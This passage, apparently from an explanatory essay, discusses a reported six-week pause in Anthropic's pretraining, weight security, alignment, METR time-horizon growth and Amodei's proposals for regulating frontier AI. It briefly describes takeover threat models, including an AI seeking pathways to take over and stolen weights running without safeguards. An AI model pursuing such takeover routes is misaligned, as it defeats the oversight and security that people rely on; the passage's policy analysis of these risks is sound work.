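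People on both sides of the dispute over method could support the delay. According to Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, so better security blocks a known pathway to takeover. Better alignment would help against pathways nobody has listed, because an AI without the goal of taking over has no reason to look for one.

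Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks, so the delay is long enough to matter but short compared with the problems it is meant to address. A company that stops because of an accident can resume once it has fixed the cause. If there was no accident, outsiders need to know what standard the company was trying to meet, and whether it met it, to judge whether six weeks was enough.

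In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Ortutay, Amodei would also block companies from training or deploying models above certain ability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Regulators could enforce such a rule without predicting how an AI might cause a catastrophe, but they would have to choose the levels, and they can't determine which level is dangerous from a measure like METR's.
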